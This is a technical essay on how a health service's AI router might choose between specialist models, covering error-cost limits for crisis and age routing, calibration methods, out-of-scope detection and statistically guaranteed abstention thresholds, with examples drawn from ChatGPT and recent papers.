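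The table changes one cost at a time.

| Change to the matrix | Default is best from | to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05% | 33.3% |
| Missed crisis costs 50, not 100 | 2.22% | 33.3% |
| Missed crisis costs 1,000 | 0.10% | 33.3% |
| Default costs an ordinary user 2, not 1 | 2.08% | 25.0% |
| Needless crisis reply costs 8, not 4 | 1.05% | 53.8% |
| Default costs a person in crisis 30, not 6 | 1.41% | 9.1% |

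The advice to hold back at 98% confidence is sensitive to the assumed costs. Halving the cost of a missed crisis reverses it, as does doubling the default's cost to ordinary users. But at p = 5%, the default is best in every row, so an operator can justify holding back on those requests without having to justify the exact figure of 100.

The last row is about the quality of the default. If it handles crises badly, the router should bring in the crisis specialist much sooner, at 9.1% instead of 33.3%. A poor enough default has no use at all. The range disappears unless

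d₀/F + d₁/M < 1

For the original matrix, the left side is 1/4 + 6/100 = 0.31. If both errors cost 1 and declining always costs c, the condition reduces to c < 0.5, which Charoenphakdee and colleagues assume.

### Who sets the costs

Clinicians are well placed to judge how dangerous an answer is to someone in crisis, but they may not know what a needless crisis reply is like for an ordinary user, so users should help score the loss of usefulness. An operator that sets the costs alone has a conflict of interest, because it loses customers when it restricts adults, while most of the harm from a missed crisis falls on the user and their family.

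Advice alone may not settle the matter. OpenAI planned an "Adult Mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. Its wellbeing advisory board unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, after the company told the board it intended to go ahead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. In early March OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely, saying that it wanted to focus on other products and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part.

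When the people setting the costs disagree, the operator can work out the limits for each of them before looking for a compromise. Suppose a psychiatrist sets the cost of a missed crisis at 1,000 and a product manager sets it at 50. Both would send a request with p = 0.05% to the adult specialist and hold back one with p = 5%. They disagree only when p is between 0.10% and 2.22%. The operator can count the requests in that range and ask them to read a sample together. In this service the average request, at about 0.5%, falls in the range, so the dispute would affect a lot of traffic. Averaging the two costs to 525 wouldn't be neutral, because the resulting limit of about 0.19% is much closer to the psychiatrist's than the manager's.

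If they can't agree on costs, they may still agree on limits. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a separate cap on the share of each class on which the classifier may abstain, so that exact costs or probabilities aren't needed. The health service could, for instance, let the router abstain on no more than 3% of ordinary requests. The Youth AI Safety Institute sets a minimum for severe harms. It required ChatGPT to pass at least 95% of the prompts that needed a crisis resource, and ChatGPT fell short on three of the five harms. Somebody still has to make the value judgement that 3% is acceptable and 4% isn't. Limits are easier to discuss than the cost of a missed crisis, but they can conceal how much harm the service is accepting.

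### ChatGPT's age prediction

ChatGPT's system for sorting users by age is a large deployed example of treating one kind of error as worse than another. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) sets out the rule of defaulting to the under-18 experience when a user's age is uncertain, and ranks teen safety above privacy and freedom. The company acknowledged a privacy compromise for adults and called it "a worthy tradeoff" in an announcement quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

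Here the default is the teen version itself, so there are only two destinations. Let p now be the chance that an account belongs to a minor. If treating a minor as an adult is k times as bad as treating an adult as a minor, the teen version is the better choice when

p > 1 / (1 + k)

With k = 9 the limit is 10%, and with k = 99 it is 1%. OpenAI's announcements give neither a limit nor a value for k. Ranking safety above privacy shows only that k is greater than 1.

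Published user counts allow a rough guess at the value of k that the stated rule implies. The Decoder reported about 100 million weekly users under 18 in March 2026, and the Youth AI Safety Institute put the total at over 1 billion in September. So an account OpenAI knew nothing about would have roughly a 10% chance of belonging to a minor. Placing such accounts in the teen version makes sense only if k is about 9 or more.

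How well the system sorts people is much less clear. The Decoder also reported that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. If that rate held for all 100 million, 12 million minors would get the adult version each week. But the figure is second-hand and predates ChatGPT for Teens, which launched in August. It also covers only permissive misrouting. Among roughly 900 million adults, an error rate of 1.3% would put about as many people in the teen version by mistake.

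Later sources give no newer rate. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said at the August launch that OpenAI had published neither false-positive nor false-negative rates. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by Torney and Radesky, lists detection of teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age among the unknowns.

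In the Youth AI Safety Institute's later seven-day test, no adult-registered account moved to the teen version. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Despite the number of prompts, the evidence is limited because the system sorts accounts and the test used only a few. A week may also be too short for a system that uses patterns of activity over time. But the testers said they were 13, which should have put p far above any limit consistent with OpenAI's rule. Either the system gave those statements little weight or it hadn't yet acted on them.

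OpenAI disputed the institute's findings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes its objection that testing may have finished before parental controls were fully active. That objection doesn't apply to the age test, which used accounts registered to adults. ABC News also notes that Common Sense Media, the institute's publisher, receives funding from OpenAI.

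There is even less evidence of strict misrouting. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults, including paying subscribers, whom ChatGPT put in the teen version. One user threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. The complaints show that the error happens and that some people strongly object to it, but not how often it happens.

The case-by-case cost c(x) of misplacing an adult depends largely on how easily they can prove their age. According to OpenAI's current help page, the verification company Persona may ask users in Italy for both a selfie and an identity document. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images. Verified users are exempt from further age prediction. For someone with a passport and no objection to the check, correcting the error takes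 a few minutes. Someone who refuses the check stays in the teen version. The help page says that adults moved there by an updated prediction can verify at any time, but that verification isn't available to every account in other situations.

Mistakes about an account also last longer than mistakes about a message. Sending a crisis message to the wrong specialist affects one answer, and the router chooses again for the next message. A minor classed as an adult gets adult norms in every conversation until the prediction changes. An operator should therefore estimate the harm from such errors over a week or month, or multiply the harm from one bad answer by the number of risky questions the user is likely to ask in that time.

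The harm from sending a minor to the adult version also depends on what that version allows. With Adult Mode, the same 12% error rate would have exposed minors to erotica, so the expected harm would have risen even if the router hadn't changed. Operators need to regrade the matrix whenever they loosen a specialist's norms.

The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to treat every user as a minor until they prove otherwise. Under the cost rule, this is right for any account with a chance above 1/(1 + k) of belonging to a minor. For a long-standing account with strong signs of an adult owner, that chance might be 0.1%, so the policy would be right only if k were at least 999. The policy would greatly reduce the number of teenagers who get adult norms by giving a false age, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to submit a selfie or an identity document, or accept a teenager's version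 of ChatGPT.

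## Making the router's confidence trustworthy

The limits of 1/95 and 1/3 are useful only if about 2% of the messages that the router rates 2% likely to be a crisis are crises. Many classifiers produce numbers that look like probabilities but don't match how often the predicted outcome occurs. An operator can compare the numbers with actual outcomes and correct some of the errors, but the usual check is weakest for rare, dangerous requests.

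### Stated confidence and observed accuracy

A router is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the requests it routes with 80% confidence, 80% should reach the right specialist. To test this, the operator of the health service could ask reviewers to pick the right specialist for, say, 1,000 past requests, group those requests by the router's confidence, and check how often the router agreed with the reviewers in each group.

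| Confidence band | Requests | Average stated confidence | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 600 | 97% | 94% | 3 points |

This router is overconfident in every band. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of requests in each band:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

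Here nₘ is the number of requests in band m and n is the total. The result is 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.3 percentage points. A stricter measure, maximum calibration error, takes only the largest gap, which is 10 points.

A perfectly calibrated router can still be useless. If 0.5% of messages are crises and the router gives every message a 0.5% chance of being one, its probabilities are right on average but don't help distinguish crises from other messages. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls this missing quality resolution, the degree to which outcomes differ between cases with different predicted probabilities. Rescaling a router's scores can't add resolution, even when it fixes calibration.

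### Temperature scaling

Neural networks often become overconfident during training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. The paper's preferred correction, temperature scaling, adjusts the network's scores after training.

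The classifier first computes a raw score z, called a logit, for each specialist. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before that conversion:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the paracetamol question gets logits of 4 for the clinician specialist, 2 for the adult, 1 for the teen and 0 for the crisis specialist. With T = 1 the probabilities are 83%, 11%, 4% and 1.5%. With T = 2 they are 58%, 21%, 13% and 8%. The order hasn't changed, so the router still picks the clinician specialist, but with less confidence. To choose T, an engineer takes labelled requests that were not used in training, finds the value that minimises the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct specialist, and then keeps T fixed.

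On one image classifier with 100 categories, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It helped less on a classifier that sorted news articles into 20 topics, which is closer to a router's job, cutting the ECE from 8.0% to 4.1%. A more flexible method that fits about 10,000 numbers instead of one raised the image classifier's ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the small tuning set. Guo and colleagues assume that the tuning data and later data come from the same distribution, which a live service can't count on.

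In the paracetamol example, T = 2 multiplied the crisis probability by five. But ordinary requests make up nearly all of a typical tuning set, so they largely determine T, and nothing ensures that the new crisis probability is right.

A detector's confidence also depends on how common each class is in its training data. Real crises are scarce, so a team might train a crisis detector on equal numbers of crises and ordinary messages. On that data, a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that a message is a crisis. In a service where only 0.5% of messages are crises, the same message has odds of 4 to 199, or a probability of about 2%. Temperature scaling can't correct this, because with two classes a score of 50% stays at 50% at every temperature. An older method, Platt scaling, multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, b. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that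 temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero. Setting b to ln(1/199), about −5.3, would correct the score here if only the proportions differ between training and use.

### Where the confidence comes from

A language model used as a router may return only a specialist's name, which leaves no logits to rescale. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) sorts methods for estimating a model's confidence into four kinds: the probabilities behind its answer, agreement between repeated answers, the model's evaluation of its own answer, and a confidence figure that it outputs. Classifier probabilities take the least computation because they come with the decision.

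With repeated sampling, the operator sends the router the same request several times and counts the answers. If 18 out of 20 name the clinician specialist, the confidence is 90%. This works without access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation, and 20 samples are too coarse for a limit of 1/95. If each answer had a 1% chance of naming the crisis specialist, there would be an 82% chance that none of the 20 did. Agreement also measures only how consistent the router is, so a router that routes by topic instead of need could send the distressed teenager to the clinician specialist 20 times out of 20.

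*When to Trust the Map* (2026), which classifies known security flaws in cars, uses agreement as one of several signals. A second check scores how well the evidence supports each answer, and a small statistical model combines those scores with the agreement rate into a calibrated probability. The system uses that probability to decide whether to accept the answer, send it for review or hold it back. The same design would suit a router, though the statistical model needs labelled examples of the errors that matter.

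Asking the model how sure it is takes almost no compute, but the answer can be badly wrong. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined a system in which several AI agents discuss a maths problem and the one that states the highest confidence speaks next. Across 23,391 answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average stated confidence was 79%, but only 52% of the answers were correct.

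Rescaling the stated confidence fixed most of the miscalibration. Temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.278 to 0.142. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from stated confidence to observed accuracy, cut it to 0.008 on answers not used to fit the function. Before the correction, accepting only answers with at least 70% confidence kept 75% of all answers, and 59% of those were right. Afterwards, the same threshold kept 14%, and 91% of those were right.

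Rescaling hardly changed the ranking of the answers. Both before and after, a correct answer had about a 72% chance of having a higher confidence than a wrong one. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, that chance was 54% on one benchmark and 44% on another, so its confidence was close to worthless on the first and slightly misleading on the second. Picking the most confident agent on these benchmarks did 5.6 and 11.2 percentage points worse than picking at random. These agents were judging their own answers, not choosing specialists, but a router's stated confidence could fail in the same way. An operator should test whether it ranks requests correctly before rescaling it.

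Training can also make a model's stated confidence more reliable. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained a small model to state lower confidence when it was wrong, and sent its low-confidence maths questions to a stronger model. Overall accuracy was between 82.4% and 82.8%, compared with 82.6% when the stronger model answered everything. A health service has few confirmed cases of a crisis sent to the wrong place, so it would have fewer errors to train on than maths questions provide.

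The router's confidence, whatever its source, may not stay calibrated across languages. Earlier studies summarised in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* found that models were generally less well calibrated outside English, and that adding calibration examples in other languages only partly helped. A limit tuned on English messages may therefore miss more crises among people who write in another language.

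### When the decision turns on a 1% risk

Suppose the health service's router gives 500 of its 10,000 requests a 0.2% chance of being a crisis, but ten of the 500 (2%) are crises. Since 0.2% is below the limit of 1/95, the router sends all 500 to the adult specialist, which causes 1,000 units of damage under the earlier cost matrix. The conservative default would have caused 550.

The router's estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, but the gap is 1.8 percentage points on 5% of the traffic, so it adds only 0.09 points to the ECE. ECE is also usually computed only from the router's confidence in its chosen specialist, so these requests appear in the top confidence band as 99.8% confident and 98% right. The 2025 review of calibration metrics also warns that ECE may not account for rare categories.

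*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that splitting the data into bands can also hide miscalibration, because errors in opposite directions within a band can cancel out. If the stakes are bounded, a low ECE limits how much someone can lose by trusting the probabilities, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes that limit as loose. It gives little reassurance when one kind of error does 100 times as much harm as another.

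Rare classes also tend to have worse calibration to begin with. In the classifiers analysed in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025), predicted probabilities became more inflated as one class became rarer. A confidence figure that is right on average may also be far too high for hard queries, since Lu and colleagues found that routers picked a wrong model 5.3 to 12.1 times as often on them as on easy ones.

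Log loss, the same average of −ln p that engineers minimise to choose T, is more sensitive to small probabilities. For the 500 misjudged requests it is 0.126, 29% higher than the 0.098 it would have been if the router had given a probability of 2%. The same error raises the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, by less than 2%. But one mislabelled message can dominate log loss, and a single crisis to which the router gave a probability of zero makes it infinite.

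The most direct check is for the operator to collect messages with crisis scores near the limit, say between 0.5% and 2%, and have reviewers count the crises. This takes a lot of reading, because even if reviewers find no crisis in 300 such messages, the true rate could still be about 1%. The check should also cover the lowest scores, because the 500 requests in the example would fall outside this range.

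### Rare crises and false alarms

Crises are also so rare that even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 100,000 users would include 150 at risk. A detector that catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm for 1% of the others would flag about 142 users who are at risk and about 999 who aren't, so only about 12% of its alarms would be correct.

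For a detector with sensitivity s (the share of real cases it catches), false-alarm rate f and a true share π of cases, the share of correct alarms is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

The same detector gives very different results depending on π.

| Population | True share | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT weekly users with explicit signs of planning or intent | 0.15% | 12.5% |
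| Requests to the example health service | 0.5% | 32.3% |

OpenAI makes the same comparison with medical tests for rare diseases, and warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. The estimates date from late 2025 and describe a general chatbot, so a health service needs its own.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. An alarm on a single message has a 4.5% chance of being right, which means 21 out of 22 are false, but the conservative default is still the right response because 4.5% lies between the limits of 1/95 and 1/3. For half the alarms among ChatGPT's weekly users to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.14%.

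### When none of the specialists fits

Softmax also explains why a router can be confident about the request from the owner whose cat swallowed a paracetamol tablet. If the adult specialist has a logit of 2 and the other three have −1, the adult specialist gets 87%. If the logits are −3 and −6, it still gets 87%, because softmax uses only the differences between logits. It therefore discards any sign in the low scores that no specialist fits well.

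One remedy is to train the router on an extra class for unsuitable requests, similar to the one in chATLAS. Another is to have the router make no choice when its score is below a set minimum, or when the request is more than a set distance from known requests. The operator can also use separate yes-or-no detectors, whose scores don't have to sum to one.

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, compared early versions of these methods. Their dataset, CLINC150, has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents and 1,200 that fit none of them. The table gives results for BERT, the classifier that best distinguished the known intents.

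| Method | Accuracy on known intents | Unsuitable requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class, 100 training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class, 250 training examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Minimum score | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Yes-or-no detector, 250 training examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |

A system that looked almost perfect on the requests it was built for missed around half of the unsuitable ones. More examples of unsuitable requests helped the extra class considerably, but they were hard to collect. Even when Larson and colleagues asked people to write them, only about 69% of the requests were unsuitable.

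The problem can return as a service adds specialists. Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested routers that score a request against a short description of each specialist. Their router makes a choice only if the best score is far enough above the median. With more specialists, an unsuitable request is more likely to match one by accident, so the gap between the best and median scores tends to grow. In the three routers compared in detail, a minimum gap tuned for three specialists let through 34% to 68% of unsuitable requests when there were fourteen.

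Overall accuracy hid this failure because only 300 of the 1,700 test requests were unsuitable. For one router, raising the limit in line with the logarithm of the number of specialists increased the share of unsuitable requests caught from 32% to 72%, while overall accuracy rose only from 66% to 69%. The drawback was that the router sent a few more suitable requests to the general service. Adding one specialist to the health service's four would require a much smaller adjustment than going from three to fourteen, but the operator should still retune the limit.

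Srun and colleagues also gave six language models a "none" option. With fourteen specialists, Llama 3.1 8B caught 26% of unsuitable requests, while Qwen3 32B caught more than 80%. These models are old, and the test used a single prompt, but the results show that a router can have the option and still often fail to use it.

In a second test with nine medical specialties, six of the description-matching routers caught 74% to 99% of unsuitable requests but sent only 36% to 66% of medical questions to the right specialty. The unsuitable requests were about subjects such as algebra and marketing, which are easy to tell from medicine. A question about a cat and paracetamol is much closer to the questions the health service is meant to answer, so its operator should collect unsuitable requests like that one.

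A router can combine distance from known requests with an explicit "out of scope" class. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, measured how far each message was from known requests and passed unfamiliar ones to a language model, which chose between three likely intents and "out of scope". On real booking conversations, sending only some messages to the model worked about as well as sending all of them. When the model saw every message, fine-tuning it raised the share of out-of-scope messages caught from 40% to 70%. But only about half of the messages it labelled out of scope were, so in a health service many people with ordinary questions would get a cautious answer.

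In *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026) compared trained classifiers with distance-based methods, which measure how closely a model's internal activity resembles that of each known class. The trained classifiers were usually better at fine distinctions, but the distance-based methods estimated uncertainty better on prompts with mixed intents and were more stable when misleading wording was added. The classes were topics such as maths and code, so the result may not extend to a clinical question from someone in crisis.

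The methods based on familiarity wouldn't help the distressed sixteen-year-old, whose question looks like a clinician's. A separate crisis detector might, if it can read the earlier messages. It could also flag the pharmacist who has taken an overdose, since a high crisis score wouldn't have to lower the clinician score. *KumbhDoot* (2026), an assistant for people at mass gatherings, uses a simple detector of this kind. It checks each message against a list of emergency phrases before its router compares it with about 520 stored examples. A phrase list is easy to audit but will miss anyone who describes an emergency in other words.

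### Knowing that a route is wrong, but not which is right

Even a well-calibrated confidence score may show that a router's first choice is doubtful without showing where else to send the request. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied a small guard model that checks messages for harm and can pass them to a larger one. Passing on a message helps only if the small model is wrong and the large one is right, and the small model's uncertainty could not show what the large model would get right. Temperature scaling lowered the small model's F1 score for picking messages that should be passed on from 0.346 to 0.259. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and the best score is 1. A router trained directly on examples of when the larger model helped scored 0.505.

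Yang, Jiang and colleagues found a similar limit in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (August 2026). Their routers chose between four ways of solving a maths problem, ordered by how much computation they used, from a single attempt to a long discussion among several agents. A router under-escalated if it chose a method earlier in that order than the first one that worked, and over-escalated if it chose a later one. If no method solved the problem, trying any of them counted as over-escalation.

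| Router | Under-escalated | Over-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule based on the problem's difficulty | 27.4% | 12.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18.0% | 33.3% |
| Larger Llama and Gemma routers | 6–11% | 63–71% |

The model's confidence in its own answer predicted well whether a single attempt had failed, but poorly which of the compute-heavy methods would succeed. A simpler policy used confidence, stated before the attempt, only to choose between one attempt and self-correction. It solved 78.0% of the problems and used about 37% fewer tokens than the gpt-oss router, which solved 73.8%.

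The study measured computation and correct answers, not norms, but its under-escalations resemble missed crises and its over-escalations resemble needless crisis replies. Replacing the simple rule with the gpt-oss router removed 9.4 under-escalations per 100 problems and added 20.8 over-escalations. If all errors of the same kind were equally bad, the change would be worthwhile whenever an under-escalation was more than about 2.2 times as bad as an over-escalation.

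That ratio doesn't apply to the health service. Many of the maths problems needed a more expensive method, but crises are so rare that, as in the earlier cost example, the harm from extra needless replies could outweigh the benefit of missing fewer crises.

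## Setting the threshold below which the router holds back

An operator who doesn't trust the router's crisis probabilities enough to use the cost-based limits can instead try several thresholds on labelled requests and keep one that leaves a tolerable error rate. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, but they should tend to be higher when the router is right. But this method takes a very large number of labelled requests when errors are rare.

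### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of requests for which the router chooses a specialist. Selective risk is the error rate among those requests. The 1,000 reviewed requests from the earlier calibration example show how a threshold trades coverage against selective risk.

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Wrong routes | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (every request) | 100% | 171 | 17.1% |
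| 70% | 90% | 126 | 14.0% |
| 90% | 60% | 36 | 6.0% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% prevents 135 wrong routes but also holds back 265 requests that the router would have sent to the right specialist.

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from Chow's 1970 rule to Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, who formalised the trade-off in 2010. Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017. A common summary is the area under the curve, and a smaller area is better. Recalibration can't improve the curve if the requests stay ranked in the same order.

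Selective risk means little without the corresponding coverage. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that selective risk is undefined for a router that always holds back, because it routes no requests. A router with 3% risk at 50% coverage is also not necessarily better than one with 5% risk at 80% coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same coverage. The risk-coverage curve is mostly noise at very low coverage, and *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting risk estimates from fewer than 50 accepted cases.

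Selective risk normally counts every error equally, but *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that other losses can replace this right-or-wrong count. The health service could use its cost matrix to plot the average damage per routed request.

### Requests unlike those used for tuning

A threshold that works on familiar requests can let through too many errors on unfamiliar ones. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a model on one dataset of reading-comprehension questions and tested it on a mix, half from the same dataset and half from another. With its own probability as the confidence score, the model could answer 48.2% of the questions at 80% accuracy. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, it could have answered 74.9%. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so it abstained on too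 few of them.

The researchers then trained a small second classifier to predict whether the model was right, using the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Half of its training examples came from a third dataset, which was unfamiliar to the model and was not the one used in the test. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 56.1%, compared with 53.7% when the classifier was trained only on familiar questions. So an operator can benefit from collecting some unfamiliar requests, even if later ones are unfamiliar in different ways.

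That study used a version of BERT, which is long obsolete. Newer models also benefit from better confidence scores, though unevenly. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models check their own answers and used the result as a confidence score. For Qwen-7B on a set of science questions, this cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%, compared with a score based on the answer's average likelihood. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the error rate fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another likelihood score did better, at 37.5%. An operator should therefore compare scores on its own traffic before choosing one.

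### When holding back helps some groups more than others

A higher threshold can improve average results while worsening them for one group of users. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, each with a misleading cue. In the X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung often had a chest tube, so a classifier could learn to look for the tube. It would then miss patients who had the fluid but no tube, including some who were undiagnosed and untreated.

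Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more. But in the hair-colour task, which used photographs, accuracy fell for the worst-served group because the classifier was wrong about them more often when it was more confident. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy rose for every group, but by different amounts. When the classifier abstained on half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

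The distressed sixteen-year-old could belong to such a group, because the question's technical wording may mislead the router into being very confident. A higher threshold would hold back vaguely worded questions from pharmacists and still let the teenager's question through. Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training classifiers to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, but this required group labels in the training data.

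A newer approach sets a separate threshold for each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested it on multiple-choice questions with three small language models in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. Their method sets thresholds for all questions, for broad groups and for narrower groups, and tries the most specific threshold first. With this method, two of the models never exceeded the limit in 500 trials on one benchmark, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

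The method reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of the two models abstained on every question and the other still went slightly over the limit. The method also gives any group with fewer than 30 calibration examples the threshold of a broader group. In a health service, distressed teenagers who write like clinicians would probably be too few to get their own threshold.

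### A procedure with a statistical guarantee

The error rate measured on a sample may be lower than the true rate. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, a paper from a student workshop in July, allow for this when choosing between a cheap model, Mixtral-8x7B, and an expensive one, GPT-4. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run both models on a set of questions with known answers. Label a question unsafe to send to the cheap model if the cheap model gets it wrong and the expensive one gets it right. Label every other question safe.
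2. Train a gate, a simple classifier that reads the question's embedding and estimates the probability that it is safe. The gate never sees either model's answer. Uddin and Bauer used 55% of the questions for this step and 15% each for calibration, for tuning a rival method and for the final test.
3. For each possible threshold, count the calibration questions that score at or above it (n) and how many of those are unsafe (k).
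4. Compute the Clopper-Pearson upper bound u, the highest true rate that is still reasonably consistent with those counts.
5. Use the lowest threshold for which u is no higher than a, the tolerated error rate. If there is none, send everything to the expensive model.

For k below n, the bound is the value of u that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (n choose i) × uⁱ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer unsafe questions if the true rate is u. Uddin and Bauer set δ to 10%. An earlier paper, Uddin, Khider and Bauer's *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), gives an example in which none of 300 questions is unsafe and the bound is 0.76%.

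The intended guarantee is that if the operator repeated the calibration many times on fresh samples, at least 90% of the calibrations would yield a true error rate of at most a among routed requests. The guarantee assumes that later requests come from the same population as the calibration requests, but it doesn't require a calibrated gate. In the earlier paper's experiments, which used tables of numbers instead of text, recalibrating the gate changed coverage by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

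### Whether any threshold can work

Before training a gate, an operator can work out how good it needs to be. Let q be the share of requests that are safe to route, T the share of safe requests that the gate lets through, and F the share of unsafe ones. Among the routed requests, the odds of unsafe to safe are (1 − q)F to qT. An error rate of at most a means odds of at most a to 1 − a, so the gate must satisfy

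T/F ≥ C, where C = (1 − q)(1 − a) / (q × a)

If C is 5, the gate must let safe requests through at least five times as readily as unsafe ones. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, q was 64.6% and the limit was 30%, so C was 1.28. For MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, q was 78.4% and the limit was 20%, so C was 1.10. When Uddin and Bauer considered Code Llama 34B as the cheap model, C was 2.75 on GSM8K and 10.92 on MMLU. They think such a simple gate usually can't reach values above 2.

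In the health service, about 0.5% of requests are crises and therefore unsafe for the adult specialist. Ignoring other kinds of misrouting, q is 99.5%. With a limit of 1%, C is about 0.5. When C is 1 or less, the router can send every request to the adult specialist and still meet the limit, so a 1% limit would protect nobody. With a limit of 0.1%, C is about 5, and a gate that let through 90% of the safe requests could let through at most 18% of the crises.

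### The GSM8K and MMLU results

Uddin and Bauer compared their method with a tuned baseline, which uses the lowest threshold that meets the limit on a separate sample, without a safety margin. The error rate here is the share of routed questions that were unsafe.

| Dataset and limit | Method | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 30% | With guarantee | 36.7% | 28.0% |
| GSM8K, 30% | Tuned baseline | 59.6% | 31.7% |
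| GSM8K, 30% | Everything to the cheap model | 100% | 35.4% |
| MMLU, 20% | With guarantee | 90.3% | 19.1% |
| MMLU, 20% | Tuned baseline | 92.6% | 19.6% |
| MMLU, 20% | Everything to the cheap model | 100% | 21.6% |

The guaranteed method met both limits and the baseline missed one, but these results come from a single random split of the data. The baseline routed about 666 of the roughly 1,118 GSM8K test questions, so its 31.7% error rate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points and is only 0.9 standard errors above the limit. The guaranteed method's 28.0% is about as many standard errors below it. A different split could easily have reversed either result.

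The limits are also loose. On MMLU, sending everything to the cheap model gives an error rate of 21.6%, so the gate had to lower it by less than two points to meet the limit. The models and tasks the researchers chose don't test the much lower error rates that a crisis route would need.

In these experiments, a request is "unsafe" if the cheaper model gets it wrong and the expensive model would have got it right. If both models are wrong, the request counts as safe, because sending it to the expensive model wouldn't have helped. By that definition, a request from a user in crisis would count as safe if both the adult specialist and the conservative default handled it badly. The health service could instead label a request unsafe whenever the specialist's answer breaks the norms that fit the user. The rest of the procedure would still apply, but people would have to grade the answers.

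The threshold search also has a weakness. The Clopper-Pearson guarantee applies to a threshold fixed in advance, as *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) states for its own routing method. Uddin and Bauer start with the lowest threshold and move up until one passes, which gives several bad thresholds a chance to pass by luck. The earlier paper cited fixed-sequence testing to argue that this needs no correction, but that method stops at the first failure, whereas this search continues past failures until a threshold passes.

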